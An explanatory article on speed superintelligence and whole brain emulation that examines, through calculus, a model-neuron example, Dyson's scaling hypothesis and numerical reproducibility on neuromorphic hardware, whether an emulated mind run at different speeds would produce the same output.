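# Speed superintelligence and the claim that an emulated mind can run at any speed with the same output

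## What speed superintelligence and whole brain emulation are

A speed superintelligence is a system that can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. Nick Bostrom defined the term this way in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and his standard example is a whole brain emulation on fast hardware. A whole brain emulation (an emulation, for short) is a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces its internal causal dynamics closely enough to behave as the brain would. The example is often accompanied by the claim that an emulation can run at any speed with the same output. Suppose a computer runs an emulation inside a virtual world, and then runs both ten thousand times faster. The emulated mind should have the same thoughts sooner, so its speed appears to be limited only by the speed of the machine.

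Bostrom describes two ways besides speed in which a system might surpass the human intellect. EA Forum's *collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across very general domains far exceeds that of any present cognitive system. An academic field with vastly more researchers and much better organisation might be an example. A quality superintelligence, according to EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, is at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between humans and other animals. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, uses an internet search to show how adding speed differs from adding people. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact online ten times sooner, if web pages also loaded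 ten times faster, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one.

The philosopher David Chalmers would not call the fast searcher more intelligent, because he treats speed and intelligence as independent. As he uses the terms in *The Singularity* (2010), a system that only becomes faster has not become more intelligent.

### Emulation and simulation

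The standard account of emulation comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It describes scanning the structure of one brain in fine detail, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model. It distinguishes emulation from simulation, which need only match a system's outputs. An emulation must produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at whatever level of detail proves to be enough. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write very much like the diarist. But if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that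 it had none.

In a footnote Sandberg and Bostrom make the distinction more exact. Take a system with a state x, which changes by a rule f under inputs I and yields outputs O by a rule g:

x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if F and f are also the same rule under a one-to-one matching of states. Here t counts steps, and the definition doesn't fix how many seconds a step takes, so a fast emulation and a slow one can both satisfy it. Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly allow an emulation to differ from its original in speed. They also concede that the brain very plausibly contains chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until two runs diverge, and that a brain would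 then fail the strict test. They fall back on a weaker test, which requires only that the model's error stay below the noise already present in the brain.

An emulation can also succeed to different degrees. It might show activity typical of brains in general, such as sleep and waking, or the full range of behaviour and learning of its species, or the activity of one individual, so that it resembles the original brain more than any other brain. The claim about speed concerns the last of these, since "the same output" means the output of a particular mind. Sandberg and Bostrom also list consciousness and personal identity as criteria but mostly leave them aside.

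How much detail an emulation needs is an open question. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules of thought down to quantum interactions. At level 4, the spiking neural network, the model contains the connections between neurons, the firing of each neuron and the changing state of the synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. Level 5, electrophysiology, adds ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages at the cell membrane. Level 6 adds neurotransmitters and the products of metabolism, level 7 adds proteins and gene expression, and later levels eventually include single molecules. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6, though two thought that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first.

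Choosing a level of detail at which to emulate the brain assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level the larger and slower processes are insensitive to the details of the smaller and faster ones. Computers have this property, so a programmer can reproduce a computer's logic operations without modelling the currents in its circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain were like a turbulent fluid, which has no such separation. The choice of level also affects speed, because it determines which processes the computer has to accelerate and how much arithmetic each second of brain activity requires.

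### Brain, body and environment

A model of a brain with no body and no surroundings would soon have nothing to respond to. The roadmap therefore describes three linked programs. The brain emulator computes the successive states of the brain, sends out motor signals and receives sensory ones. It may also receive facts about the body, such as its glucose level. The body simulator turns motor signals into movements of a virtual body and generates the sensory signals that body would send back. The environment simulator maintains a virtual world around the body and computes how that world responds.

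Suppose an emulated person reaches for a cup. The brain emulator sends out motor signals, and the virtual arm moves. The environment simulator computes the contact between fingers and cup, and the body simulator returns a sensation of touch, which affects the next motor signals. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system's outputs alter its later inputs. An error or delay in any of the three programs can therefore affect the other two.

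Sandberg and Bostrom also describe an emulation that controls a physical body. In this case, the body simulator does little more than translate between neural activity and physical signals. A robot's arm cannot move ten thousand times faster just because its controller runs ten thousand times faster. The claim of unlimited acceleration therefore applies to fully virtual emulations, where one computer system can in principle speed up the brain, body and environment by the same amount.

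### Subjective time and outside time

The speedup factor, s, is the number of seconds of brain activity the computer emulates per second of outside time, which is time measured by clocks in the physical world. Subjective time is time measured by the emulated brain's own processes, and it equals outside time multiplied by s. (Whether the emulation feels that much time pass is a separate question.) At s = 1, the emulation runs at the speed of a living brain. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run slower than that if computing power turns out to be the scarce resource.

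| s | One second outside | One-metre fall (0.45 s) | Eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 11 months |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 75 minutes | 9 years |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 5.2 days | 913 years |

Bostrom's examples, which Milan reproduces from the book in *On the potential of superfast minds*, mostly agree with this arithmetic. Bostrom writes that at s = 10,000, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, three seconds outside is a little over eight subjective hours, and a four-hour afternoon is about four and a half subjective years. At s = 1,000,000, he writes, the emulation could complete a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. A subjective millennium would take 8 hours and 46 minutes. These totals cover nights as well as days, so an emulation faithful enough to need sleep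 would have to fit its sleep into them.

His best-known image is less exact. A friend drops a teacup, and a mind running at s = 10,000 watches it fall over "several hours". A cup dropped from height h takes √(2h/g) seconds to land, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). A one-metre fall therefore takes 0.45 seconds, or about 75 subjective minutes. For the fall to last three subjective hours, the cup would have to drop from nearly six metres, or s would have to be about 24,000 for a one-metre fall. The error doesn't affect Bostrom's point that the physical world would look almost motionless to such a mind.

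A much larger number, ten million, also appears in discussions of machine speed, and *Superintelligence 5* repeats it from Bostrom's chapter. It is the ratio between the clock rate of a processor, about 2 GHz (two billion cycles a second), and the peak firing rate of a neuron, about 200 Hz. This ratio is not a value of s, because a clock cycle and a neural impulse involve different amounts of work. In one cycle, a processor core performs one or a few operations. Between two impulses, a neuron combines the signals arriving at all its synapses, and a computer modeling the neuron has to simulate that process in many small time steps, each requiring multiple operations.

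Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of a mouse neuron requires between 0.3 million and 4 million floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) to simulate one second of activity. A 2 GHz core that performed one such operation per cycle could then run a single neuron at between 500 and 6,700 times its natural speed, or a thousand neurons at between half and about seven times natural speed. If a brain has N neurons, each neuron requires c operations per second of activity, and the hardware delivers C operations per second, then the speed-up s over natural speed can be at most C/(Nc). C depends on both the clock rate and the number of processors. The peak firing rate of a neuron does not appear in the formula.

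Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating the whole mouse brain would take roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second at s = 1. Reaching s = 10,000 would thus take about 10¹⁸ operations per second, without allowing for memory, traffic between processors, or the physical, logical and technical limits on computation that Sandberg (2018) sets out.

### Origins of the idea

The idea that machine minds might surpass human minds through speed alone is older than Bostrom's term for it. Chalmers traces one version to the artificial intelligence researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published "The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence" in 1985. According to this argument, the speed of computers doubles at regular intervals, but once machines of human-level intelligence design the processors, faster processors will make the designers faster and the intervals will shrink. Chalmers calls the result a "speed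 explosion". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the broader idea of a technological singularity in a 1993 article, in which he also wondered what a dog's mind would gain from running very fast. In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson wrote about emulations specifically, and Sandberg and Bostrom cite him on the economic impact of brains that people could copy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, described the speed explosion in 1996. He supposed that computing speed doubles with every two subjective years of design work. The first doubling takes two years of outside time, the second takes one year because the designers now run twice as fast, the third takes six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so speed would grow beyond every bound within four years. Most of that growth would come near the end, with the fourteenth doubling, which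 carries the designers past s = 10,000, falling about two hours before the four years were up.

Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop the process well short of infinity, and that Yudkowsky no longer endorses the argument from hardware trends. The series also depends on chip factories and laboratory tests accelerating along with the designers. It further depends on the assumption that a designer at s = 2 does in one year exactly the work that would otherwise have taken it two, which is the same claim made about emulations.

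### The present state of brain emulation

Emulation of a human brain remains a distant prospect. Complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. The largest human sample that Zanichelli and colleagues report at the resolution of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time; the nearest attempts cover about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish and half of the worm's neurons. Closed-loop models of the worm already reproduce some basic behaviours, and models of the whole fly brain predict neural responses involved in feeding and grooming, but work on the mouse and human brains is still at the proof-of-concept stage. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same findings, identifies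 scarce experimental data as the main obstacle, ahead of hardware and algorithms, and suggests that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. For the human brain, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a timescale of a few decades. Part of the difficulty is that a wiring diagram does not determine how a circuit behaves. According to Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, neuroscientists usually cannot infer the strength and time course of synaptic signals from structure alone. They also lack the data needed to train a model to do so, which are molecular images and recordings of activity from the same tissue. An emulation with the wrong time courses would get the timing of its own signals wrong at every value of s, including s = 1.

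## The argument that running faster leaves the output unchanged

Sandberg and Bostrom allow an emulation to match its original "possibly with a speed difference", but they don't argue for this. It reflects ordinary usage in computer science, where a program that emulates an old games console still counts as an emulator when it runs on a faster machine. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter comes closer to giving a reason. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he considers an agent that interacts with an environment, and observes that if both speed up at the same rate, their interaction changes only in speed. He adds that the speedup has no net effect if no external clock measures absolute time.

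Both remarks rest on the argument, called here the time-scaling argument, that multiplying every rate in a mind and its surroundings by s changes only the timing of events. The core of the argument is a short piece of calculus.

### A brain with a given input

Let x stand for the complete state of a brain at whatever level of detail the emulation uses, including, say, every membrane voltage and every synaptic strength. Let u stand for the signals that arrive from the senses, and y for the signals that go out to the muscles. The state changes at a rate that depends on the present state and the present input, and the output depends on the state:

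dx/dt = f(x, u), y = g(x).

This is the continuous counterpart of the step-by-step rule in Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation. Now define a second history, xₛ, which passes through the same states s times as fast, so that xₛ(t) = x(st). At s = 1,000, xₛ reaches after one second the state that the original brain reaches after 1,000 seconds. By the chain rule,

dxₛ/dt = s · f(xₛ(t), u(st)).

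A system will therefore follow the fast history if it starts in the same state as the original, if all its rates of change are s times larger, and if it receives at time t the input that the original received at time st. Its output is g(x(st)), which is just y(st), the original output delivered s times as fast. (Strictly, f must also be regular enough that a starting state and an input determine only one future. The usual neuron models meet this condition.)

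The compressed input u(st) is easy to overlook. Suppose that engineers speed up the brain but leave its input as it was. The state then obeys dx/dt = s · f(x, u(t)). In subjective time, τ = st, the same equation reads

dx/dτ = f(x, u(τ/s)),

which describes an ordinary brain, at its ordinary speed, with an input that unfolds s times too slowly. At s = 1,000, a spoken word that lasts half a second would take more than eight subjective minutes to arrive. The brain still follows its old rule, but it follows it on different input, and the calculus gives no reason to expect the old output.

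### Closing the loop

Engineers can play a recording at a thousand times its normal speed. A brain's input is not a recording, however, because much of it depends on what the brain has just done. Let e be the state of the body and the virtual world together, and let the senses deliver the signal u = k(e). The world changes according to its own state and the brain's output:

de/dt = h(e, y).

Substituting for u and y gives dx/dt = f(x, k(e)) and de/dt = h(e, g(x)), and no outside input remains. If z stands for the pair (x, e) and F for the two rules together, then dz/dt = F(z), and the fast history zₛ(t) = z(st) satisfies

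dzₛ/dt = s · F(zₛ).

One can picture z as a point moving through a space with one dimension for each variable in the brain and the world. At every place in that space, F gives the point's direction and speed. Multiplying F by s changes only the speed, so the point follows the same path s times as fast. The input no longer has to be compressed separately, because a world that runs s times as fast also delivers its signals s times as fast.

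The argument could fail if s multiplied f but not h, because the direction of travel would change, and with it the path. The path could also change if F depended directly on t, as it would if the virtual world displayed the time from a clock in the computer room.

The speedup s can vary over time. The subjective time elapsed is then the integral of s over outside time, and the emulation still follows the same path. When s = 0, the emulation is paused. Hutter points out that if computing power grew hyperbolically, the subjectively infinite future of a virtual population would fit into a finite outside time. For example, if s = T/(T − t), the subjective time elapsed by time t is T · ln(T/(T − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches T. Physical limits would probably stop this growth, as they would the speed explosion.

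Hutter also argues that the inhabitants of such a world could not recognise a speedup if all the extra computing power went into speeding up people and surroundings uniformly. To detect the change, an inhabitant would have to compare her thoughts or her pulse with something else, such as a pendulum or the length of the day, and everything available for comparison is part of z. If her heart beats twice per swing of the pendulum at s = 1, it beats twice per swing at s = 1,000. She would therefore say the same things about the passing of time at either speed. Hutter makes an exception for a world with a window onto the physical one, through which the inhabitants would see everything outside slow down. The derivation does not apply to people who look through the window, because it lets in a signal that is not part of z.

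### The same argument in discrete steps

A digital computer doesn't move smoothly from state to state. It calculates each state from the one before:

z(n + 1) = Φ(z(n)).

Each step of the emulation has two durations. The first, Δt, is the amount of brain time the step represents, which might be 0.1 milliseconds. It appears in Φ because a voltage decays further in a long step than in a short one. The second, δ, is the time the machine takes to calculate the step, and it does not appear in Φ. The speedup factor is s = Δt/δ, so a machine that takes 0.1 microseconds to calculate each 0.1-millisecond step runs at s = 1,000. Replacing its processors with ones ten times as fast cuts δ to a tenth and raises s to 10,000, but the sequence z(0), z(1), z(2), ... stays the same.

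A programmer could also gain speed by making Δt larger, but that changes Φ and produces a coarser model of the brain rather than the same model running faster. The discrete argument also assumes that two machines compute Φ identically. Random noise in the model, or tiny rounding differences in a chaotic system, can make even two runs at the same speed diverge.

### Two pulses and one neuron

A single model neuron can show the difference between speeding up everything and speeding up only the brain. In a leaky integrate-and-fire model, each incoming pulse raises the neuron's voltage, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value between pulses, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. Suppose the leak has a time constant of 20 ms, so a voltage V above rest falls to V · e^(−d/20) after d milliseconds. Suppose also that the threshold is 15 mV above rest and each pulse adds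 10 mV. One pulse cannot make the neuron fire. But if a second pulse arrives 5 ms after the first, the voltage from the first has decayed only to 10 · e^(−0.25) ≈ 7.8 mV, so the total reaches 17.8 mV and the neuron fires.

At s = 1,000 the leak is a thousand times as fast, so the time constant is 20 microseconds. If the pulses arrive 5 microseconds apart, the exponent is still 5/20, the sum still reaches 17.8 mV, and the neuron fires. If the pulses still arrive 5 ms apart, 250 time constants pass between them and almost nothing remains of the first pulse when the second arrives. The voltage then peaks at 10 mV, and the neuron does not fire.

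| s | Time constant | Interval between pulses | Peak voltage | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 5 ms | 17.8 mV | Yes |
| 1,000 | 20 µs | 5 µs | 17.8 mV | Yes |
| 1,000 | 20 µs | 5 ms | 10.0 mV | No |
| 3 | 6.7 ms | 5 ms | 14.7 mV | No |
| 0.5 | 40 ms | 10 ms | 17.8 mV | Yes |

The mismatch need not be large to change the result. The neuron fires only if the interval between pulses is shorter than about 0.69 time constants (the natural logarithm of 2), which is 13.9 ms at natural speed. If the pulses stay 5 ms apart, the neuron stops firing once s exceeds 2.8. A mismatch can also make a neuron fire when it should not. Two pulses 20 ms apart normally reach only 13.7 mV. If the neuron ran at half speed and the pulses kept their spacing, less of the first pulse would leak away before the second arrived, and the sum would reach 16.1 mV.

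### Slowing down, and Dyson's version in physics

The derivation does not require s to be greater than 1. At s = 0.001, an emulation would take about 17 minutes to simulate each second of brain activity and would give the same answers, only later. Testing the argument therefore would not require a very fast computer. Researchers could run one emulation in its virtual world at two speeds, both slower than real time, and compare the results. The slow case also counts against the intuition that great speed must add something to the content of a thought. Anyone who holds that an emulation at s = 1,000 would reach different conclusions from the original, even with its surroundings accelerated too, should be able to explain what would be lost at s = 0.001.

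The physicist Freeman Dyson was interested in the slow direction. In *Time without end* (1979) he asked whether life could continue forever in a universe that expands and cools, and he based his answer on what he called the biological scaling hypothesis. Imagine copying a living creature quantum state by quantum state, so that the copy's Hamiltonian is

H_c = λUHU⁻¹,

and copying its environment in the same way, so that the temperature changes from T to λT. According to the hypothesis, the copy is alive and subjectively identical to the original, and the speed of all its vital functions changes by the factor λ. H is the original creature's Hamiltonian, the operator that represents a system's energy and determines how its quantum state changes. U matches the states of the original one-to-one with those of the copy, which may consist of quite different material. Dyson had values of λ below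 1 in mind.

The factor λ corresponds to s. In quantum mechanics a state ψ obeys the Schrödinger equation, iħ · dψ/dt = Hψ, so multiplying H by λ multiplies the rate of every change by λ, and the copy reaches at time t the state that corresponds to the original's state at time λt. Dyson thought that this link between energy and time made his hypothesis plausible, though he called it purely theoretical and beyond any experimental test. The temperature must also be multiplied by λ, because heat moves a system between states with probabilities that depend on the ratio of energy to temperature. For a copy with λ = 0.01, a room at 300 kelvin would be like a room at 30,000 kelvin for an ordinary creature. A similar mismatch arises when a brain is sped up but its environment is not.

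Dyson accordingly defined subjective time as the integral of the creature's temperature over outside time. He took a "moment of consciousness" to last about one second at 300 kelvin, so it would last 100 seconds at 3 kelvin. He warned that his law concerns different copies of a creature, each adapted to its own temperature, and does not describe a single snake warming up. The snake's metabolic rate rises exponentially with temperature, not in proportion to it. Heat also speeds up some chemical reactions more than others, so warming a real brain disturbs the relative timing of its processes. An emulation avoids this difficulty because its body temperature is a number in the model, which can stay at 37 °C whatever the value of s.

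Krauss and Starkman (1999), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, accept the hypothesis for the sake of argument but deny that it would allow life to go on forever. One reason is that if empty space has a constant energy density, as observations of the accelerating expansion suggest, then radiation fills the universe at a fixed minimum temperature. A creature could keep lowering its own λ, but its surroundings would not cool below that minimum. The universe may therefore not supply the scaled environment that the scaling relation requires, though this does not count against the relation itself.

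*The Anthropic Principle and the Duration of the Cosmological Past* (2005) connects the hypothesis with an older dispute about the nature of time. It presents Dyson's idea as one form of rescaling time under relationism, the view that time consists of relations between events. A strict relationist would say that if everything ran twice as fast, nothing would have changed. The claim about emulations is more modest. Clocks outside the computer keep their old rate, so the emulation has a definite speed relative to them, and the claim is only that this speed makes no difference inside the emulation.

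### What the argument assumes

The calculus is sound, so any doubt has to concern whether a real emulation would satisfy the equations. That depends on six assumptions:

1. The variables at the emulated level of detail fix the brain's behaviour, so that nothing left out of x matters.
2. A computer can calculate how those variables change.
3. All the rates inside the brain increase by the same factor.
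4. The body and the environment speed up by that factor too.
5. Nothing in the brain, the body or the environment takes its timing from an outside clock.
6. The hardware can actually deliver the chosen value of s.

Only the last four concern speed. If either of the first two is false, there may be no faithful emulation even at s = 1.

### Whether the emulated level fixes behaviour

If x leaves out something that affects the brain, then x and u together do not determine dx/dt, and the derivation cannot begin. Sandberg and Bostrom's answer is scale separation, which they illustrate with a computer and a laser. A laser's light comes from a vast number of atoms interacting with an electromagnetic field, yet physicists can predict how the patterns of light grow and decay without following the atoms. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that in the brain, a simple rule for the strength of a synapse might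 replace its detailed chemistry, or concentrations might replace individual molecules. But they also mention a finding that stimulating a single neuron can influence a sensory decision, so very small disturbances sometimes grow into differences in behaviour.

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru have recently attacked the assumption. In Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), Milinkovic calls the brain's computation "scale-inseparable". Ion channels, dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives signals), circuits and the whole brain all act on one another at once, and he sees no clean boundary between an algorithm and the matter that carries it out. He also calls this computation hybrid, because continuous voltages and chemical gradients interact with discrete events such as nerve impulses, and says it depends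 on the brain's limited supply of energy. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises the view: the scales are so densely coupled that a change of activity at one alters the entire computation. If so, a model that begins at the level of whole neurons has the wrong f at every speed. Milinkovic adds that brains compute in physical time, which might seem to count against changing the speed in particular.

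However, dense coupling is compatible with scale separation. Ion channels and a neuron's voltage affect each other, but the standard equations for the nerve impulse represent the channels only by the fraction that are open, and they work well without tracking each one. An emulation needs a manageable number of variables that capture the effect of the small processes on the large ones. Whether such variables exist is an experimental question, and the most informative experiments so far come from the fruit fly.

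Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modeled the fly's central brain with about 127,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the same general kind of simple unit as in the two-pulse example. They took the connections from the fly's wiring diagram, predicted which neurons excite and which inhibit, and left only the strength of a single synapse as a free parameter. The model predicted that activating 11 of 106 types of neuron would fire a motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's proboscis during feeding. When the researchers used light to activate the same 106 types in living flies, the flies lifted the proboscis for 10 of the 11 predicted types and for only 4 of the other 95. The wiring mattered a great deal. Simulated sugar always triggered the motor neuron with the real connection strengths, but did so in only 1 of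 100 runs after the researchers shuffled them.

It is remarkable that so crude a model does so well, and this would be hard to explain if every scale mattered to every other. But the test measured only whether the proboscis moved. Shiu and colleagues think the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, so its success is little evidence about timing. Some of its errors also point to missing chemistry. The model predicted no role in feeding for a cell type called Usnea, which experiments had shown to be important. The model leaves out neuropeptides, a class of chemical messengers. When the researchers disabled a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides, only in Usnea cells, the effect was the same as silencing those cells. Zanichelli and colleagues list neuromodulators, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and direct electrical junctions between neurons among the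 other details whose importance is poorly understood.

If a level proves too coarse, modellers can move to a finer one. The derivation still holds there, since x can consist of concentrations or molecules as well as voltages. If no level above single atoms were enough, emulation would probably be out of reach. Milinkovic and Aru's view is therefore a serious objection to building an emulation, but a much weaker one to speeding up an emulation that works. Their point about energy can be met by including energy in the model, so that a neuron runs short of glucose at the same place on the path at every speed. Their point about physical time can also be met, as far as behaviour is concerned, because a reaction affects the brain through its rate relative to other rates, and f includes all of these. Milinkovic and Aru are most concerned with the separate question of whether such a digital system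 could be conscious. Even for consciousness, they don't insist on living tissue, only on a physical system organised in the right way.

Speed does affect the choice of level of detail in one way. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that modellers could ignore the birth of new neurons, which takes more than a week to have effects, if an emulation only had to work faithfully for a few days. At s = 10,000, three subjective days last 26 seconds, and the slow growth and retraction of dendrites, which takes months in a living brain, would matter within minutes. A model that was good enough for an afternoon's experiment at natural speed could therefore go badly wrong in an afternoon at high speed, although the error would appear at the same subjective age in both cases, as the time-scaling argument predicts.

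### Whether a computer can calculate the brain's dynamics

Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brain activity is Turing-computable, or that any uncomputable part has no relevant effect on behaviour. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, with unlimited time and memory. The assumption rests on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that such a machine can compute whatever a physical system can. Hutter adopts a strong form of the thesis for all of nature but remarks that it is seldom essential to his discussion. He is right at least about the scaling of time, because the calculus holds for any suitable f, computable or not, and Dyson's slow creature involves no computer. The assumption that f is computable is needed only to run the brain on a digital machine.

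The most serious doubt comes from the brain's continuous quantities. A voltage can in principle take any value in a range, and an exact value has infinitely many digits, which no digital computer can store. Theorists have shown that idealised networks with continuous values could perform "hypercomputation", which means calculating things that no Turing machine can. *Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems* (2022) discusses this work and its difficulties. For instance, a continuous system cannot exactly test whether two quantities are equal, because the answer has to jump while the quantities change smoothly. Siegelmann and Fishman's theory of analog computing (1998) therefore excluded such tests inside the network and made its inputs and outputs discrete. The 2022 paper finds that analog networks share both the generative power and the logical gaps of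 artificial intelligence models, and concludes that complex dynamics are not enough to explain the mind.

Sandberg and Bostrom reply that hypercomputation would require a precision that brains don't have. Synapses are unreliable and heat jostles every molecule, so the later digits of a voltage carry no usable information. Each additional bit halves a computer's rounding error, so a modest number of bits can make it smaller than this noise. Sixteen bits divide a range of 100 mV into steps of about 1.5 microvolts, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom put the background noise in electrical recordings from brain tissue at tens of microvolts.

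## How closely two runs at different speeds would agree

A rounding error smaller than the brain's noise can still change what an emulation does later, because small differences may grow. Whether this counts against the time-scaling argument depends on what "the same output" means, and the phrase has at least three meanings.

The strictest meaning of agreement is step-by-step identity, in which each step of the fast run matches the same step of the slow run in every bit. A looser meaning is statistical agreement. Neurons of each type fire at the same average rates and with the same irregularity in both runs, though a particular neuron may fire at different moments. A third meaning is agreement in character, in which the emulated person does something in each run that the original person might have done in the same circumstances. Sandberg and Bostrom describe this when they write that emulations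 may differ from one another through noise or chaos, but should stay within the range one would expect of the original under the same noise or chaos. Both runs may be in character even if an emulated woman names Bach as her favourite composer in one and Brahms in the other.

Sandberg and Bostrom concede that a chaotic brain would fail their strict test, and they cite work showing that even three connected neurons can be chaotic. But their concession is about comparing a brain with its emulation. The time-scaling argument compares two runs of one emulation, where agreement is easier to achieve because a computer can copy an emulation's state bit for bit, while nobody can measure a living brain's state exactly. The two runs can therefore start out identical, and chaos has no difference to amplify unless the machines introduce one along the way.

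### Where differences come from

A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can introduce a small difference between two runs. In double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A model neuron may have to add up signals from thousands of synapses. To gain speed, engineers often divide the sum among more processors. Each processor adds up its share, and the machine then combines the subtotals. Changing the number of processors therefore changes the order of addition and sometimes the last digit of a voltage.

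The order in which signals are added can also differ between runs on the same machine, if each processor adds them as they arrive and the network does not always deliver them in the same order. Late signals cause larger errors. SpiNNaker, a computer developed at the University of Manchester, links large numbers of simple processor cores that send one another short messages, much as neurons send impulses. Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, warn that a message arriving in the wrong time step can make the results unpredictable. In their version of the software, a core that runs out of time discards the messages it has not yet processed. If shortening δ, the time the machine takes over a step, causes messages to be discarded, it also changes Φ, the rule that produces the next state, because that state now depends on how many messages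 the machine had time to handle.

Lengthening Δt, the brain time that each step represents, also changes Φ. In *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018) measured the effect on single model neurons in SpiNNaker and in NEST, a simulation program for conventional computers. With steps of 0.1 ms, the voltages from both systems almost exactly matched a precise reference solution. With steps of 1 ms, SpiNNaker's neurons tended to fire slightly early. NEST's tended to fire slightly late because the program rounds each firing time up to the end of the step.

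Many models also use random numbers, which may represent unreliable synapses or background activity from the rest of the brain. A program generates these numbers from a starting number called a seed. If the fast and slow runs use different seeds, they receive different noise from the start, whatever their speeds.

### How a small error grows

Suppose that two runs differ by ε₀ in the voltage of one neuron, and that the difference doubles every D milliseconds of subjective time. After t milliseconds it is

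ε(t) = ε₀ · 2^(t/D).

Suppose the initial difference ε₀ is 10⁻¹⁴ mV, roughly the rounding error of a double-precision voltage, and the doubling time D is 20 ms. This value of D is illustrative, since the true rate would depend on the network. The difference then grows about a thousandfold every 0.2 seconds, reaching 11 microvolts after 0.8 seconds and 1 mV after 0.93 seconds. A difference of 1 mV is enough to decide whether a neuron close to its threshold fires. More precise arithmetic that made the initial error a million times smaller would delay the divergence by only 0.4 seconds.

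Speeding up the emulation does not make it more chaotic. At s = 1,000, the error reaches 1 mV in 0.93 milliseconds of outside time, which is still 0.93 seconds of subjective time.

Real networks do not follow the formula exactly. In a single leaky neuron that does not fire, a voltage error shrinks because the leak gradually removes the effect of the neuron's earlier state. Van Albada and colleagues point out that voltages with different starting values converge if the neurons receive the same input. Errors spread when they make a neuron fire that otherwise would not have, because the extra impulse can reach thousands of other neurons. Many simulators also restrict firing to whole time steps, so a difference of 10⁻¹⁴ mV may not affect any impulse until some voltage comes extremely close to the threshold.

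Sandberg and Bostrom's weaker test, which measures error against the brain's own noise, suits this case well. That noise is far larger than the rounding error of 10⁻¹⁴ mV, and if the brain is chaotic, the disturbances it causes grow too. If a person could relive the same minute with different molecular noise, her brain would also diverge from its first course. The rounding error puts the emulation on another course that the brain might have taken.

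This reasoning works best for errors that fall randomly in both directions. With nine binary digits after the point, SpiNNaker stores a synaptic strength of 0.0878 nanoamperes as 0.0859, about 2% too low, and it also rounds other strengths down. An error that always has the same sign is a bias, and a large enough bias could change a person's typical behaviour even if each error were smaller than the noise.

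### Restoring exact repetition

Engineers can also remove the differences between runs. Both runs must start from the same bits and use the same Δt, number format and seed. The program should tie each random number to a particular neuron and step, so that the numbers do not depend on the order in which processors request them. It should add signals in a fixed order, regardless of when they arrive, and start each step only after all the messages it needs from earlier steps have arrived. Any outside input must enter at the same step in both runs. Under these conditions, a machine at s = 1,000 performs the same calculations as a machine at s = 0.001 and produces the same bits, even if the emulated brain is chaotic.

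Fixed-point arithmetic, which SpiNNaker uses, helps two runs agree. It represents every quantity as a whole number of small units, and whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the available memory.

At least one fast brain simulator can already repeat a run exactly. *neuroAIx-Framework* (Kauth, Stadtmann et al., 2023) describes this simulator, a cluster of FPGAs, which are chips with circuits that can be reconfigured after manufacture. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth et al., 2025), a review of such machines, reports that neuroAIx can replay a simulation with bit-equivalent results. The review does not describe replays at deliberately different speeds, but the clock rate is not an input to the calculation.

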